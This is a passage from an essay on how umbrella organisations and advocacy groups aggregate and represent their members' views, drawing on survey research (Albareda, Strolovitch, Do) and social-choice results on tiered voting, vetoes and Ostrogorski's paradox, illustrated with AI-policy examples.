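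In his dissertation, *Unpacking interest groups*, Albareda examined whether organisations could both involve their members and deal efficiently with officials. He used a 2015 survey of about 2,000 groups active at EU level. Of the 738 that answered, he analysed 268 business and citizen groups. He measured member involvement by whether a group had a general assembly and local branches, and whether members took part in decisions on positions and strategy. He measured organisational capacity, meaning the structures for dealing with officials, by whether a group had specialised committees, influential leaders, and senior staff who controlled hiring and the budget.

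Albareda's analysis sorted the groups into four clusters. Of these groups, 87 (32%) were strong on both capacity and involvement, 98 (37%) had capacity but not much involvement, 39 (15%) had involvement but not much capacity, and 44 (16%) were weak on both.

On these measures, there is no sign that involvement and capacity generally get in each other's way. Across the clusters, 126 groups were strong on involvement and 185 on capacity, including 87 that were strong on both. That is about the number expected if the two were unrelated, and it would be lower if one tended to hinder the other.

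However, the measures are easy to meet. A group could count as strong on involvement if it had local branches and a general assembly, which about 96% of the groups had, even if its members had no part in deciding its positions. Members helped decide positions and strategy in only about a third of all groups, and in 61% of those strong on both involvement and capacity. Mixed membership seemed to make involvement harder. Each additional type of member, such as firms alongside national associations, raised a group's odds of having capacity without much involvement by about 27%.

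Albareda also found in the dissertation that groups with more organisational capacity had more access to Commission officials, but groups that involved their members did not. This seems to conflict with his earlier finding with Braun that officials gave more access to groups that decided by consensus or qualified majority. Both results could be right if officials respond to the appearance of agreement. A group can reach consensus without involving most of its members, as long as those members stay silent.

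### Leaders with interests of their own

A less charitable explanation is that leaders mainly serve themselves. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few leaders come to rule any large organisation, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". He had studied socialist parties and trade unions, mainly in Germany, whose commitment to democracy made them the least likely places to find oligarchy.

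He reasons that thousands of people cannot run an office or negotiate together, so they appoint a few to do it. Those few become experts, control the flow of information and depend on their posts for income and status. Most members are busy, and many are grateful that somebody else is doing the work. In time the leaders become hard to replace and start to put the organisation's survival ahead of its original purpose.

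Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy is too strong. In the 1950s, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and his colleagues described an American printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for office. The members of an umbrella organisation are also unusually well equipped to control its leaders, because they have professional staff who can read a draft and get a general secretary dismissed. Greenwood and Webster knew of one general secretary who lost his post after promoting his industry on a trade mission to China without consulting his members. Another lost his for trying to broaden a membership that two large firms dominated, which suggests that the biggest members may rule, rather than the staff. Michels's argument is probably stronger lower down, in a national union whose members have less time and information than its officials.

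In 1969 the political scientist Robert Salisbury compared the leaders of interest groups to entrepreneurs. In his theory, an organiser invests in starting a group and offers people benefits in return for dues, such as services, companionship or the chance to express a belief. As long as members think the benefits are worth the dues, the organiser can spend any surplus on other things, including lobbying that the members never asked for. A member organisation that values the newsletter and the contacts may therefore keep paying dues that fund lobbying for positions it has not read.

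Greenwood and Webster found signs of this kind of slack. Firms and national associations often stayed in European associations out of habit, and some paid fees of more than €1 million without regularly reviewing them. Others stayed to keep the association from taking positions that could damage them. Salisbury's entrepreneur would be free to choose positions when members stayed out of habit, but not when they stayed to protect themselves.

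### When consensus leaves little to say

Members who stay mainly to block positions they dislike push an organisation towards the lowest common denominator, a position no member objects to. For example, a business association might include firms that sell AI systems and firms that buy them, which disagree about who should pay when a system causes harm. The sellers would strike out a sentence that makes the developer liable, and the buyers would strike out one that makes the user liable. The association would then publish a statement both can accept, that liability rules should be "clear and proportionate".

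If members want nearly the same thing, though, their common position can be bold and specific. Greenwood and Webster list conditions that help, such as a stable industry, members of similar size with similar activities, and a common enemy. They thought EuroChlor, the chlorine producers' association, had the best conditions, because all its members faced EU plans to phase out the mercury used in production. They thought EuroCommerce, which covers retail, wholesale and distribution, had the worst. A cross-industry association that takes a position on AI is probably more like EuroCommerce, because some of its members build AI while others buy it or compete with it.

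David White, who headed a regulatory unit at the Commission, complained that some opinions from umbrella organisations had lost all their content by the time they reached him. He would have preferred to hear that some members thought one thing and some another.

The simplest way for leaders to handle disagreement is to avoid subjects on which their members will never agree. Experienced general secretaries knew that state aid and tax harmonisation were such subjects, for example, and did not raise them. An industry can also split into small, specialised associations that agree more easily, although officials then have to deal with more associations.

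Many European associations once consisted only of national associations, but from 1991 most of them followed the chemical industry's example and let large firms join directly. Some admitted only firms. Without a layer of national associations to consult, they could agree on positions faster and dilute them less. But the change caused some of the most bitter disputes Greenwood and Webster came across, because national associations stood to lose their role as intermediaries between firms and Brussels.

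Other solutions changed how associations made decisions without changing their membership. Most associations never voted or voted only in extreme cases, but some found that members were more willing to compromise when the statutes included a majority-voting rule. At least one association appointed an "issue champion", a member that negotiated privately with the others and returned with a text that needed only one meeting. This saves time, but the champion must have staff to spare. The associations that Greenwood and Webster considered most mature gave their secretariats considerable freedom to act, and the best of them could change what members thought their interests were.

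Members can get round a deadlock by working through another association. When national differences blocked agreement in its own sector, a British drinks association paid a small fee to join a European leisure association, where nobody had a competing interest, and got that association to adopt its views.

Most of these methods produce a clearer position by giving some members less say. That may be acceptable if the alternative is a paper with no substance. Requiring consensus does not protect every member either, because a veto helps only the members that use it. Albareda and Fraussen point out that even a lowest common denominator position may reflect only the better-resourced members. Greenwood and Webster's evidence is from 1998 and covers only business, so the methods may be more or less common today, and unions and charities may use them differently.

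### Whether members must take part to be represented

Buth (2012), in *Speak to Me Only with Thine Ayes?*, rejects an assumption behind much of this criticism, that an organisation represents its members only if they help decide its positions. She separates acceptability, which is how an organisation forms a position, from acceptance, which is whether members and supporters agree that the organisation represents them.

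Buth argues that environmental groups mostly represent others in two ways described by the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. Like trustees, they follow their own judgement, which they base on research and experience. They also act for nature and future generations, who cannot vote for them or take part in working groups. On this view, a vote by a group's members on its water scarcity policy does not make the policy more representative.

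She studied five environmental groups at EU level, including BirdLife Europe and Greenpeace, using documents, websites and interviews. Their supporters can show acceptance by signing a petition, donating to a particular project or volunteering. Professional staff may even make a group more representative, because they can run online campaigns that give supporters more chances to respond.

It is hard to know what supporters have accepted. Buth herself notes that supporters of the RSPB, a British bird charity, may not realise that it belongs to BirdLife Europe, and she leaves a more systematic study of their acceptance to later research. Petitions are a poor test of acceptance, because people who disagree do not sign. Her argument also fits a constituency such as a river, which has no opinion about the wording of a position paper, better than it fits people like Mirela, who have opinions and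 could be asked for them.

Other research suggests that members have more say than the critics fear. In a survey of about 2,000 civil society organisations in five European countries and at EU level, members generally had a strong influence on policy positions, and hiring professionals did not always reduce it. The evidence on umbrella organisations is less encouraging. Kröger's *Better Representation outside of Parliament?* found that farming, environmental and anti-poverty groups had only a limited ability or willingness to work together under European umbrella organisations.

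These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because researchers measure different things. *Member Influence and Involvement in Civil Society Organizations* (Bolleyer and Correa, 2020) distinguishes the work members do for an organisation from the influence they have on it. A member can do a great deal of work and have little influence. Albareda's survey mostly recorded whether a group had structures that would allow members to take part, so it measured neither work nor influence directly. Buth's indicators record support for a position the organisation has already taken.

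Surveys of influence come closest to answering the question, but leaders or senior staff usually complete them on behalf of the whole membership. A leader who reports that members have a strong influence may be thinking of the 30 or 40% who reply. None of these studies asked members, including those who don't reply, what they wanted before the drafting began and then compared their answers with the published text, so they can't show what gets lost.

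## Disadvantaged subgroups inside the groups that represent them

Researchers who cannot see an organisation's early drafts can still look at which issues it works on and whom those issues affect. This can show what happens to disadvantaged subgroups, the people within a constituency who face a further disadvantage. Mirela belongs to one such subgroup, migrant hotel workers. She shares most of her interests with other hotel workers, but only the migrants need an explanation in another language.

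The study of overlapping disadvantages is usually called intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined in 1989. Feminists of colour had already complained that the women's movement treated white women's experiences as those of all women, and that the civil rights movement treated black men's as those of all black people. A black woman could therefore belong to both movements' constituencies and find that neither movement's agenda included her problems.

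### Four types of issue

The political scientist Dara Strolovitch's 2007 book *Affirmative Advocacy* made this complaint measurable. She describes the research in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*. In 2000 she surveyed 286 national American organisations that spoke for women, people of colour or people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them. Each organisation rated its activity on four policy issues from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active). Strolovitch chose the issues so that each affected a different part of the organisation's constituency.

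| Type of issue | Whom it affects | Women's organisations | Black organisations | Economic justice organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | In theory, the whole population | Social Security | Social Security | Social Security |
| Majority | The constituency, roughly equally | Violence against women | Racial profiling | Welfare reform |
| Advantaged subgroup | A relatively well-placed part of the constituency | Affirmative action in higher education | Affirmative action in higher education | Minimum wage |
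| Disadvantaged subgroup | A part that faces a further disadvantage | Welfare reform | Welfare reform | Public funding for reproductive health services |

"Advantaged" here is relative. A minimum-wage worker is badly off by most standards, but has a job, unlike many of the people an anti-poverty group speaks for. An issue's type also depends on the organisation. Welfare reform affects most of the people an economic justice group speaks for, but only the poorer part of a women's group's constituency.

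A large majority of the organisations were significantly less active on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups than on issues affecting advantaged ones. Women's and black organisations, for example, did far more about affirmative action in higher education than about the welfare reform that Congress passed in 1996, although the reform had major consequences for poor women and people of colour.

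The lowest average score in the survey, 1.16 out of 5, was for the work of 66 economic justice groups, which are concerned with poverty, on public funding for reproductive health services. Only eight of them had done anything about it. If every group answered the question, those eight averaged only about 2.3, so even they were not doing much.

Strolovitch (2006), in *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?*, found that the small size of many disadvantaged subgroups did not explain this. An organisation with few staff might sensibly prioritise issues that affect most of its constituency, but the organisations she studied gave considerable attention to advantaged-subgroup issues however many people they affected, and did not do the same for disadvantaged-subgroup issues. *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, her short summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, adds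 that the gap persisted even when a disadvantaged-subgroup issue affected many more people than an advantaged-subgroup issue did.

Part of this evidence relies on estimates by the organisations themselves, whom Strolovitch asked in a survey what share of their constituency each issue affected. These estimates may be wrong, but correcting them would probably strengthen her result. Her interviews suggest that leaders played down how many people were affected by disadvantaged-subgroup issues. If they also did so in the survey, some issues that seemed to affect few constituents actually affected many, and the organisations were neglecting more people than the figures imply.

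A more serious weakness is that the survey used only one or two issues to represent each type of issue. Any one of the 22 issues it covered might have been unusual for reasons unrelated to whom it affected. But the pattern held across all the types of organisation, which makes it less likely that the choice of issues produced it by accident.

### How leaders explained their priorities

Strolovitch found that most leaders sincerely wanted to represent their poorest or most marginal constituents, and many groups had adopted practices meant to correct the imbalance. They often fell short because leaders tended to describe issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups as narrow and issues affecting advantaged subgroups as common to everyone, regardless of how many people each issue affected.

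This matters a great deal in an umbrella organisation that prefers issues that unite its members. A secretariat can put university admissions on the agenda as a shared concern by describing them as a question of equality for all women. But if it describes welfare as a question for poor women, it is likely to leave it to whichever members are interested.

Many leaders also assumed that the benefits of their other work would trickle down. Sometimes they do. A limit on how closely software may monitor hotel workers would help Mirela as much as anyone. But a right to an explanation would help her less than her colleagues if the explanation came only in German. Benefits trickle down when the subgroup faces the same obstacle as everyone else, but on most issues in Strolovitch's fourth category, it faces a different one.

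Other leaders thought the issue belonged to somebody else. The director of one economic justice organisation told Strolovitch that it had done nothing on public funding for abortion because its focus was "on economic questions". He thought the Democratic Party should put less emphasis on subjects such as abortion and adopt a populist economic programme that would persuade white men to "vote their pocketbook". But abortion funding is an economic question for a woman who cannot afford another child. A second director said his organisation only signed on to such campaigns, which he called "other people's stuff".

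### Could something else explain the gap?

Specialisation is the most defensible reason for a group to leave an issue out. *Niche Activism* (Levitsky, 2007) describes social movements whose organisations concentrate on particular issues or tactics, such as lawsuits, lobbying or protest, and rely on one another for the rest. In such a movement, an anti-poverty group can leave reproductive health to other organisations without neglecting anyone, as long as those organisations take it up.

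Strolovitch also asked reproductive rights organisations about public funding. They were somewhat more active on it than the economic justice groups, but far less active than they were on late-term abortion or the rules for insurers' abortion coverage. Neither kind of organisation made poor women's access to these services a priority, and each might have assumed that the other was dealing with it.

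Disadvantaged subgroups also had few specialist organisations to rely on. Strolovitch (2007) counted 1,015 national social and economic justice organisations in the United States, including 125 general women's organisations but only 30 for women of colour and 15 for farm workers and migrant workers.

Public opinion does not explain the gap well either. Welfare and affirmative action were both unpopular in the 1990s, so a cautious group might have wanted to avoid both. In 1996, Congress passed welfare reform and California's voters banned affirmative action in public education, employment and contracting. Yet women's and black organisations defended affirmative action much more energetically than welfare.

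Leaders' views of which issues they could win probably explain more of the neglect of disadvantaged subgroups. *Reliable Representatives* (Do, 2024) reports that the political scientists Ashley English and Kathleen Marchetti both attributed this neglect partly to a preference for "winnable" issues. Strolovitch's second survey, carried out in 2007, fits this explanation. About half of the feminist, economic justice and women's health groups said that their priorities had become harder to pursue since 2000, as did 58% of those representing women of colour. Across all types of organisation, respondents were far more likely to say this about issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups. But an issue's chances also depend on how many organisations work on it, so leaders who avoid an issue because it seems unwinnable make it harder to win.

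Advocacy groups' reliance on foundations and wealthy donors may also matter. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Whose Interest* reports a survey of American national advocacy groups with about 368 replies (a 44% response rate). Most of the groups regarded giving money as the main requirement for membership. Marchetti has argued that a group usually benefits from catering for supporters who can contribute resources and whose preferences are less complicated.

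This is plausible but hard to separate from the way leaders describe issues. Someone who spends every week talking to graduates with money to give could sincerely come to believe that university admissions matter to everyone. Funders can also have the opposite effect, for example when a foundation pays specifically for work on poverty. Strolovitch found that the gap remained after she controlled for other possible causes, so probably none of these explanations is enough on its own.

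### Later studies and a challenge

*How interest group advocacy is shaped by state policy environments* (Marchetti, 2015) examined whole agendas instead of four chosen issues. Marchetti surveyed more than 200 advocacy groups in 14 American states about what they had worked on in 2010 and 2011, then judged whether each issue mainly concerned people with overlapping disadvantages. State-funded childcare counted, for example, because it would mainly benefit low-income mothers. Most groups had no such issue on their agenda, and few had more than one.

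Groups paid more attention to these issues in states with more women in the legislature. A difference of 25 percentage points in women's share of the legislature, roughly the gap between Tennessee and Colorado, was associated with one additional issue, which is a lot when the usual number is zero. However, the comparison covers only 14 states, and those with many women legislators differ from the others in many ways.

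Marchetti also found that groups that met legislators more often paid less attention to overlapping disadvantages. The association was small, and the causation could run either way, since groups with mainstream agendas may find it easier to get meetings. The result is still awkward for umbrella organisations, because regular access to decision-makers is one of the main things they offer their members.

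English (2019, also summarised by Do) studied written comments to government agencies, which resemble responses to a consultation on AI. English found that women's organisations mentioned women with overlapping disadvantages but often left out differences of race, ethnicity, nationality or class.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Do's own research. He used 256,522 bill analyses that staff of the California legislature wrote between 1997 and 2018, which list the organisations that sent letters for or against each bill. His research assistants identified 1,887 organisations in these lists that represented black, Latino or Asian people. He then counted these organisations' letters on the issues that Strolovitch had assigned to each type.

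| Organisations | Share of letters on the disadvantaged-subgroup issue | Share on the advantaged-subgroup issue |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% (welfare) | 2% (affirmative action in education) |
| Latino | 9% (welfare) | under 1% (affirmative action in education) |
| Asian | 2% (violence against women) | 0.6% (affirmative action in state contracting) |

Strolovitch found the opposite. When Do sorted all the bills into her four types, not just those on the issues she had named, the gap narrowed but still favoured disadvantaged subgroups.

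He explains this by saying that such groups have little money to give politicians, so their influence depends on legislators believing what they say about their community's needs and how it might vote. A group that spoke only for lawyers and business owners would lose that credibility. The letters are also public, so anyone can check whom a group has been working for.

Do's measure has an advantage over Strolovitch's because it records what organisations did, not what their staff remembered doing. But it has two problems. First, the number of letters depends on the number of bills. If a legislature considered 100 welfare bills and five affirmative action bills, a group might send one letter on each of ten welfare bills and one on each affirmative action bill. Do's method would make the group look twice as active on welfare, though it sent no letter on 90 of the welfare bills. California's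 1996 ban probably left the legislature with few affirmative action bills to consider, which could explain much of his result.

The second problem is that all letters count equally. The director who signed on to "other people's stuff" would score one point for each signature, the same as an organisation that spent months on the bill. Strolovitch found that groups' work on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups was more often symbolic, and counting letters doesn't separate symbolic support from serious support. Organisations may well support their poorer constituents readily when a bill comes up but devote few resources to them.

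Do also compared the groups' positions with the views of 2,000 people from racial minorities on 19 policy questions. He placed both on a single political scale and measured how far their distributions overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap. The overlap was 0.47 for minority women with less college education and 0.45 for those with more. When he separated the respondents by race and sex, the better-educated were closer to their groups in four of six comparisons. The largest gap was among black men, at 0.77 for the better-educated and 0.69 for the rest. Among Latinas, the less educated were closer, at 0.42 against 0.36. On this evidence, minority organisations do not hold noticeably elitist views. But Strolovitch's complaint was about the work groups do on policies, and a group can agree with its poorer constituents about a policy without working on it.

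The gap may also have changed since 2000. Strolovitch, in *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, cites American and European research that found the same neglect, but notes that many more organisations now say they take overlapping disadvantages into account. Some newer ones, such as the National Domestic Workers Alliance, founded in 2007, were built on that idea. She is using three surveys to examine how much organisations' practice has changed. European groups may differ from American ones, at least where they rely more on public grants and less on rich donors.

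### The four types in disputes over AI

A trade union federation could sort its work on AI in the same way. Faked videos of politicians are a universal issue, and software that monitors workers is a majority issue. Payment for journalists and actors whose work companies use to train models is an advantaged-subgroup issue. Mirela's request for an explanation in Romanian is a disadvantaged-subgroup issue. There may well be more workers who struggle with the local language than journalists and actors, but the federation can easily present payment for training data as a principle that protects everyone's work, while translation sounds like a detail.

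The scheme fits the real case of SyRI, the Dutch system for flagging possible benefit fraud. SyRI was a majority issue for the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, the national council for people on benefits, because any of them might come under suspicion. It was closer to a disadvantaged-subgroup issue for the trade union federation FNV. Most workers could lose their jobs and need benefits one day, but at any given time claimants are a worse-off minority of the people a union federation represents.

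Based on Strolovitch's findings, one would expect FNV to leave the matter to others, but it supported the lawsuit. Joining other organisations' case is somewhat like signing on to their campaign, though going to court requires much more than a signature. The case shows that a broad federation and a specialised body can approach the same system from different positions. It also suggests that a specialist can make it easier for a federation to act by doing the early work and showing that the issue is worth pursuing, though one case cannot establish how federations usually behave.

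In Mirela's case, migrant hotel cleaners have no equivalent of the Cliëntenraad, so her request has to pass through organisations where it is always a minority concern. A modest bias in each organisation can add up. Suppose her local branch, her national union and the European umbrella organisation each pass on 80% of the advantaged-subgroup issues they receive and 50% of the disadvantaged-subgroup ones. Then 51% of the advantaged-subgroup issues reach the final agenda, compared with 12.5% of the disadvantaged-subgroup ones. Overall, this favours advantaged subgroups by about 4 to 1, although each organisation favoured them by only 1.6 to 1.

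The figures are invented, and the layers of a real federation would not all share the same bias. In a branch where most of the cleaners were migrants, translation would matter to the majority, and the branch would almost certainly pass the issue on to the national union. The national union would then have to decide how much weight to give that branch against the others.

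## How combining votes in tiers can reverse or erase preferences

Mirela's request could get lost even if her national union weighted every branch fairly and nobody in the chain was biased. An organisation discards information when it turns many views into one and passes only that one upwards. Economists and mathematicians have worked out how much can be lost under different aggregation rules, though many of their results describe worst cases, which may be rare in practice.

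### Majorities of majorities

A hypothetical umbrella organisation has nine member organisations of nine people each, and both levels decide by majority vote. Five of the member organisations back a proposal, each by 5 votes to 4. In the other four, all nine people oppose it. The umbrella organisation adopts the proposal by 5 votes to 4, although only 25 of the 81 people (31%) support it.

If nine such umbrella organisations belong to a larger one, a proposal can pass with 25 supporters in each of five of them, or 125 people out of 729 (17%). With t tiers and groups of k at every tier (where k is odd), the smallest share of people that can win is ((k + 1) / 2k)^t. As the groups get larger, this share falls towards (1/2)^t, which is 25% for two tiers and 12.5% for three. Mirela's branch, national union and European umbrella organisation form three tiers.

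Böttcher and Kernell (2021) proved in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* that a proposal can pass with the fewest supporters when groups are the same size at every tier. For example, 81 voters split into nine groups of nine can pass a proposal with only 25 supporters, while three groups of 27 would need at least 28.

Results can be worse when member organisations differ greatly in size but each has one vote. Suppose two unions have 1,000 members each and a third has 98,000. A proposal can pass with 501 supporters in each of the two small unions, who together make up about 1% of all members. Giving larger unions more votes would prevent this, but somebody has to decide how many. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the weight of different groups should itself be decided democratically, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers.

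The most extreme reversals almost never happen by chance. If the 25 supporters in the first example had joined the nine organisations at random, the odds against that reversal would have been more than 100 million to one. Milder reversals are common when opinion is evenly divided. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, calculated how often most groups would vote one way and most people the other. With three equal groups, this happened 16.2% of the time if each person voted as if by coin toss, and 12.5% if every split of the vote within a group was equally likely. With many groups and an evenly split electorate, the figure approached 20%.

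They also found a real case near the French city of Caen, where 18 towns send representatives to a joint council. In the 2001 local elections, the left won about 54% of the votes and control of 13 towns, but only 26 of the council's 70 seats, because the right won the two largest towns.

*Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2019) reports that the candidate with the most votes has lost about 8% of the time over two centuries. The chance of such a loss, estimated from models fitted to state results, is about 40% when the national margin is within one percentage point and still 15% when a modern Democrat leads by three points. The figure for close elections hardly changed between periods with different voters, states and parties, which suggests that the tiers are the main cause.

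Tiers do little harm when one side has a clear lead and its supporters are spread evenly. In *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations*, the physicist Serge Galam shows that if groups form at random and decide by simple majority, the side with more than half the support at the bottom eventually wins at the top. Suppose 60% of a large population favours a proposal and an organisation picks 81 people from that population at random. The proposal would win about 97% of the time in a direct vote among the 81 and about 94% of the time if they voted in nine groups of nine.

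Even when people are assigned to groups at random, a majority can lose if ties favour the existing position. In Galam's *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (2013), a challenger who loses every tie needs more than 77% support at the bottom to win after many tiers. With 70% support, the challenger has only a 42% chance of winning any given group's vote after three tiers, and almost none after six. These figures are for groups of four, in which ties are frequent. An umbrella organisation that keeps its old position whenever its members are deadlocked has the same kind of bias.

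Tiers can help on questions with a right answer. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, modelled animal groups that split into subgroups before deciding. Splitting discarded the minority view in each subgroup, which made decisions less accurate when individuals had independent information. When many individuals relied on the same cue, splitting tended to make decisions more accurate, because the large group then behaved like a smaller one, in which the shared cue had less influence. Tiers might therefore help if most of a union's members had read the same misleading article about an AI system, but they don't help when members want different things.

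### When every member has a veto

Many umbrella organisations look for consensus instead of voting. Suppose each of n members independently objects to a proposal with probability p, and a single objection blocks it. The proposal then survives with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, about 60% of proposals survive in an organisation with 10 members, but only 21% in one with 30. Most of the blocked proposals are popular, since even among 30 members they have fewer than two objectors on average.

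Vetoes at different tiers add up. If ten member organisations each need the agreement of all ten of their branches, 100 branches can each veto a proposal, and fewer than 1% of proposals pass.

The formula assumes that members decide independently, which is rarely true. If all 30 members thought alike, they would object together or not at all, and 95% of proposals would survive. If they formed ten blocs of three like-minded members, 60% would survive, the same as with ten independent members. But a single member that objects to half of all proposals can undo much of this benefit, because no more than half can then survive, however rarely the others object.

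Objections may also cluster on certain subjects. Suppose nobody ever objects to half of the proposals, while each member has a 10% chance of objecting to each of the others. The average chance of objecting is still 5%, but now 52% of proposals survive among 30 members. Of the survivors, 96% come from the half that nobody objects to, so the organisation publishes many positions but almost none on the subjects its members disagree about.

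It is hard to tell how often vetoes do this much damage. One business leader reported easy agreement 85% of the time. If 30 members objected independently, each could object to only about 0.5% of proposals for agreement to be that common. It seems more likely that members' views are correlated, or that the staff had already removed the difficult issues.

Requiring consensus does little harm when an organisation has few members who want similar things, or when an objector only wants a change of wording that the others can accept. Relaxing the rule slightly also helps. If the organisation with 30 members went ahead despite one or two objections, 81% of proposals would survive instead of 21%, under the original assumption that each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting. But the one or two objectors may be the members whom the proposal affects most.

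### When silence counts as agreement

Suppose an umbrella organisation asks its 30 members to choose between positions A and B. Twelve reply, favouring A by 10 to 2. The other 18 don't reply, but they would have favoured B by 16 to 2. The organisation records A as its position, although its members prefer B by 18 to 12. Leaders of European umbrella organisations often told interviewers that they treated silence as consent. If this organisation's secretariat does the same, it can report that 28 of its 30 members accept A.

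Twelve replies is realistic, since the leader of one business group estimated that 30 to 40% of its members could be active on most positions. The large gap between the views of active and silent members is an assumption. If just six of the 18 silent members had favoured A, most members would have favoured it. If 16 members had actively supported A, the views of the other 14 could not have changed the result. Silence does no harm when silent members have much the same views as those who reply.

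Voting in tiers can sometimes correct for uneven turnout. Suppose three unions have five members each. In two of them, everyone favours B, but only two members of each union vote. In the third, everyone favours A and votes. A wins a direct ballot by 5 to 4, although the members prefer B by 10 to 5. If each union decides first and then casts one vote, B wins by 2 to 1. Böttcher and Kernell used a similar three-group model to show that voting in tiers can represent all eligible voters better than a direct ballot does.

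This works only if the silent people are concentrated in groups that share their views. Böttcher and Kernell cite research showing that full-time, better-paid and more skilled workers are more likely to take part in union votes. If part-time cleaners are a silent minority in every union, no union's vote will reflect their views.

### When issues come in packages

Suppose an umbrella organisation has two drafts of a paper on AI at work, covering monitoring, explanations and dismissals. Draft X calls for new laws on all three, while draft Y leaves all three to collective bargaining. Members prefer the draft they agree with on more issues.

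| Share of members | Monitoring | Explanations | Dismissals | Preferred draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 40% | X | X | X | X |
| Majority view | X (60%) | X (60%) | X (60%) | Y (60%) |

If the members vote on one issue at a time, they adopt X's position on all three, but if they vote on the drafts as a whole, they adopt Y. Either result has majority support, so whoever chooses the voting method determines the outcome.

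This is Ostrogorski's paradox. In a 1989 column, Kelly traces it to the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt, who published it in 1976. They named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an earlier writer who had warned against mixing several issues in a single contest. Also in 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a related paradox, in which a majority of voters are on the losing side on a majority of issues. That happens here too, because voting issue by issue leaves 60% of the members on the losing side on two of the three issues. *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité* (Mbih and Valeu, 2016) shows that either paradox can occur without the other. The two paradoxes always occur together when the number of issues is odd and the same side wins on every issue.

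*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) shows that there is always a compromise package that can survive a final vote while departing from the majority view on fewer than half of the issues. In the example, the organisation could keep X's positions on monitoring and explanations but adopt Y's on dismissals. Then 80% of the members would agree with at least two of the three positions. The other 20%, in the third row of the table, would disagree with all of them. Some voting rules try to prevent this by guaranteeing "justified representation", which gives any large enough like-minded group a share of the result.

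The strict form of the paradox, in which the losing package wins on every issue, is rare. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, by Gehrlein and Merlin, it cannot occur with two issues, and its probability in a large electorate is always below 2% with three and almost zero with four. The ordinary form, in which the losing package wins on most issues, must be at least as common.

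The strict version and Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least 75% across the issues. For more than half of the members to disagree with more than half of the winning positions, more than a quarter of all members' answers must be on the losing side. The ordinary version can still occur, because the package that wins the overall vote may owe some of its support to an issue on which it has a very large majority.

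The example also depends on members treating the issues as equally important. If those in the first row cared mainly about monitoring, they would prefer draft X, which would then have 60% support. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that some voting advice websites, such as Smartvote, account for how much each issue matters to a user. An umbrella organisation could also ask its members how much each issue matters to them.

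### When a position needs reasons

Officials usually want to know why an organisation holds a position, which creates another difficulty. Suppose three unions are deciding whether to call for a new rule on software that scores workers. They agree that the rule is needed only if the scores are unreliable and existing law does not deal with the problem.

| | Are the scores unreliable? | Is there a gap in the law? | Is a new rule needed? |
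|---|---|---|---|
| First union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second union | No | Yes | No |
| Third union | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each union's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. If the umbrella organisation reported them, it would tell officials that the scores are unreliable, that the law has a gap, and that no new rule is needed. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts where several judges decide a case together. The organisation could instead follow the majority's reasons to their conclusion and call for a rule that two of its three members oppose. Or it could oppose the rule without being able to give a reason that most of its members accept.

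*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) shows that majority voting is safe from such contradictions when every logical connection between the questions can be broken down into links between no more than two of them. For example, suppose all members accept that anyone who wants AI systems to keep logs must also want workers to have access to those logs. If one majority wanted logs and another opposed access, at least one member would belong to both majorities and so contradict itself. Three majorities, however, may have no member in common, as is the case in the table.

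If three unions answered each of the first two questions by tossing a coin, they would face the dilemma in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or 9% of the time. Unions that share an analysis of the problem should face it less often. An organisation can avoid it by publishing the conclusion without reasons, but officials then miss some of the information they wanted.

### When some people care much more than others

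Ordinary votes do not record how strongly people feel. Suppose three unions of equal size must choose one priority, and each worker divides 10 points between higher pay and explanations of AI decisions. Everyone in the first two unions gives 6 points to pay and 4 to explanations. Everyone in the third gives all 10 to explanations. Pay wins by two unions to one, although workers give it an average of 4 points and give explanations an average of 6.

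Researchers measure this kind of loss as distortion. It is the total welfare from the best option divided by the total welfare from the chosen option, in the worst case the voting rule allows. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost. In the example, the ratio is 6 to 4, so the distortion of this procedure is at least 1.5.

Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, calculated the worst-case distortion when people vote in districts. Each person divides one unit of value among m options. Each of k equal-sized districts picks one option, and the option that most districts pick wins. If every district picks the option with the highest total value to its voters, the worst-case distortion is 1 + mk/2. If every district instead picks the option with the most first choices, it is 1 + 3m²k/4. With nine districts and ten options, these formulas give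 46 and 676. A single group that used its members' ratings would have a distortion of 1, so the increase to 46 is due entirely to the tiers.

The worst case is contrived. Every district picks a different option, so a tie-break decides the winner. People in the winning district hardly care which option they get, while many people elsewhere care a great deal about an option that loses. It also requires more options than districts, and an umbrella organisation with dozens of members rarely considers dozens of options.

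Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also ran simulations with real ratings of eight jokes, using 100 raters at a time. Dividing the raters at random into five districts raised the average distortion of first-choice voting by about 4%, and dividing them into 25 raised it by about 6%. When the researchers kept the worst of 100 random divisions for each set of raters, the average distortion was almost five times as high as without districts. The members of an umbrella organisation divide people by country and occupation, which is neither random nor designed to do harm, so the usual loss probably lies between these results.

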